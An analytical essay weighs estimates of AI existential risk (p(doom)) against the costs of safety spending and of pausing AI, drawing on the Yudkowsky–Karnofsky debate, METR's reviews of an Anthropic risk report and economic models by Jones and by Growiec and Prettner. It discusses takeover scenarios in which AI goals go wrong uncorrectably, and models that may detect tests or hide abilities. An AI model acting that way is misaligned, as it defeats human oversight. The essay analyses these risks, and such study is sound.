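p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that someone builds AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ is the chance that initially good goals go wrong later and can't be corrected. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. Research that halved p₃ would lower p(doom) to about 16%, a reduction of only a sixth, because many of the systems that started out well would still go wrong later. Two people who agree on p(doom) can therefore disagree a good deal about what a research programme would achieve.

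Yudkowsky denies that his case relies on tiny probabilities. He says that large projects should not be guided by arguments that multiply a minute chance by an enormous payoff, and that there are much likelier dangers to work on. He thinks the danger from AI is large and that humanity as a whole has a real chance of averting it. One donor's money shifts the odds only slightly, but that is true of any large effort that either succeeds or fails. For example, if 10,000 researchers together cut the risk by one percentage point, each cuts it by one in a million on average, which is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. That probability is small but far larger than the one in Pascal's mugging.

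Karnofsky disagreed in a recorded *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). He saw existential risks as "really low probabilities in general", and thought that most of the danger lay in disasters that would kill many people but not everyone. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change with only a thin slice for extinction, and Yudkowsky didn't dispute them. Their real disagreement was over whether AI was a special case, as Karnofsky expected Yudkowsky to say. Yudkowsky thought that whatever ends or saves humanity will probably be something unlike current trends, such as an AI that improves itself.

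If the risk is several per cent, Yudkowsky is right that the danger itself isn't a tiny-probability case. But Karnofsky's worry can still apply to a particular programme, which might cut the risk by only 1 in 100 million, or not at all, or might even raise it. An advocate who responds by pointing to 10^50 future lives, the sort of figure Karnofsky accepted for the sake of argument, is no longer relying on medium-sized probabilities. With that many lives at stake, even a cut a trillion times smaller would look overwhelmingly valuable, so the argument depends on fanaticism. A useful check is whether the programme would still be worth funding if only people now alive counted.

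### Estimates from 0.01% to more than 95%

Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. Other prominent researchers backed him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

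Other people's estimates are much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The gap is even wider than it looks, because a catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers published in 2024. Growiec and Prettner collect several other figures, including one from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

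| Who | What they estimated | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI doom | over 95% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone within a decade | over 10% |
| AI researchers (median) | Existential risk from AI | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | about 3% |
| Experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 2% |
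| The same experts | AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters | AI doom | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | AI doom | under 0.01% |

Rewording the question changed the researchers' median by a factor of two, and moving the date from 2030 to 2050 changed the experts' answer by a factor of nearly seven. People easily lose track of such details. For example, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then restates it as "by 2030".

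Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe depend much more on who is asked than on how the question is asked. Suppose a $10 billion programme would prevent one in a hundred AI catastrophes. At the researchers' two median estimates, 5% and 10%, it would save an expected 4 million or 8 million lives, an excellent use of money in either case. At 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit, it would save an expected 8,000 lives, at $1.25 million each.

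One way to choose between forecasters is to look at how well they have predicted AI progress so far. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. If superforecasters think catastrophe is unlikely because they expect slow progress, their estimate deserves less weight. But predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting whether it will kill people, and nobody has a track record on the second question.

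Shendruk objects that these numbers have no data behind them and sound more scientific than they are. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the practice as making up a number because the real considerations are too hard to keep in mind. They are right that nobody can derive 10% from past extinctions. But a funder who ignores the numbers still has to decide whether to pay for the programme and, like Carlsmith's gardener, will be acting on some implied estimate. It is probably best to check whether the decision changes across the range of plausible numbers, and here it often does.

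Probability estimates can be badly wrong. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, but by 2008 he thought this estimate was "complete gibberish". His chapter describes an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common. They were right 87% of the time when they put the odds that they were right at 10,000 to 1, and 90% of the time when they put them at a million to 1 or more. He suggests that when an expert says "a million to one" without hard data or a well-tested model, the true odds are more like 20 to 1.

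This is a reason to distrust both LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's figure of over 95%, but it doesn't tell us how to adjust them. The quiz questions had two possible answers, so people who knew nothing would have been right half the time. There is no similar starting point for estimating the probability of human extinction. Yudkowsky warns that people like to use this research against their opponents and forget to apply it to themselves.

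A single p(doom) also doesn't show how much an action would change the risk, which is what a funder most needs to know. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) partly addresses this. Every week, several leading AI models forecast the chance of various catastrophes, including how it would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on questions that have been resolved, but such questions can't show how well the models forecast catastrophes that have never happened.

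### METR's doubts about a reassuring report

AI companies now publish their own assessments of these dangers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) mostly gives its conclusions in words. It describes the expected harm from known misalignment (goals that differ from what people intended) as "low", and severe misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". These terms are too vague for an expected-value calculation. With eight billion lives at stake, a risk of 1 in 1,000 means 8 million expected deaths and a risk of 1 in a million means 8,000, yet both might be called low.

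The company also lists reasons why it might be wrong. Its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, they may detect tests more often than it thinks, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they get larger.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the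 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

So the experts think the risk is low but doubt they would know if it were high. Ord and colleagues' method of accounting for flawed arguments shows how much this doubt can matter. Suppose a company's argument supports a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the company's figure. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why better methods of assessment could be worth a lot of money even if the models turn out to be safe.

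METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's reason for agreeing will eventually stop applying, because models keep getting more capable.

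### What should a country pay?

Jones approaches the question through Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

In his main model, there is a one-time 1% risk that AI kills everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he varies the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.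 For example, if the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same, the best level is zero.

These results, which Jones calls stunning, seem to come from comparing the effect of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. Lowering someone's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million, so on his own figures the programme costs four times as much as it is worth. With the full cost included, the first dollar would bring only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best level of spending would be zero. The initial risk would have to be about 10%, rather than 1%, to justify spending 15.8% of GDP. The simulations use the same equations, so their average is probably too high as well.

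This doesn't show that safety research is a waste of money, because its assumed effectiveness is a guess, and perhaps a very pessimistic one. The guess is that $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 830,000. If the money would instead lower the risk by 1 in 1,000, it would be more than 800 times as effective. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending much more on preventing catastrophes depends on the same kind of guess.

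Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. They imagine a benevolent planner who can either forgo advanced AI, with growth of 1.75% a year, or build it and let it run the economy, with growth of 30% a year if all goes well. The answer depends heavily on a number, θ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the results are:

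| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

If θ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, so even enormous wealth can't make up for much risk of losing everything. At 1 or below there is no ceiling, and the planner will accept much larger risks for enough wealth. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of how individuals behave put θ above 1, but they admit that applying it to human extinction is "uncharted territory". A fairly small change in θ, from 1 to 1.5, makes the acceptable risk about 160 times smaller. A planner who fully grasped how many people eight billion is could still not know which value of θ to use.

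They also estimate that, even when θ is 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is so high because the economy is growing at 30% a year, so giving up seven-eighths of consumption only puts people about seven years behind. It doesn't follow that anyone should give up seven-eighths of their income today.

Growiec and Prettner say that even on LeCun's low estimate, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption. But in their calculation they assume that AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance of bad goals at the start and a 1% chance of goals going wrong later. That makes the risk about 2%, some 200 times LeCun's figure. Their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety may well be right, but this calculation gives people who share LeCun's view no reason to accept it.

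### The cost of waiting

An expected-value calculation also has to count the people whom AI might save. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If the risk is 10%, removing a hundredth of it would be more than enough. If the risk is 0.01%, even removing it completely would save an expected 800,000 lives, so the pause would do more harm than good.

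Counting years of life instead of lives makes a pause easier to justify, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill every child. Expecting greater benefits from AI makes a pause harder to justify. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't quickly lose their value as people get richer.

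Growiec and Prettner reply that AI might create new dangers, such as engineered diseases, and that the other threats to humanity's survival are too small for AI to do much good by removing them. This is a reasonable point about extinction, but it leaves out ordinary deaths. About one person in 130 dies every year without any catastrophe, and better medicine could prevent those deaths.

The benefits are uncertain too. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which summarises Jones's earlier model for effective altruists and extends it, cites a tentative 30% chance that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least a decade this century. Growiec and Prettner's planner assumes such growth whenever AI goes well. The extension also allows for pausing to work on safety, and for growth without advanced AI. That growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people would still get richer without deploying it.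 A pause also gives up much less than a permanent ban, since it would only delay most of AI's benefits.

Many AI researchers now seem to think that some delay is worthwhile. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But someone could support slowing down because they think the risk is high, because they expect little from AI, or because they think a pause would be easy to enforce. Enforcement matters as much as the other two considerations. If researchers spend a year's pause learning how to make AI safe, a small reduction in risk is enough to outweigh the lives lost to delay. If other developers carry on, the pause may lead to deaths without making anyone safer.
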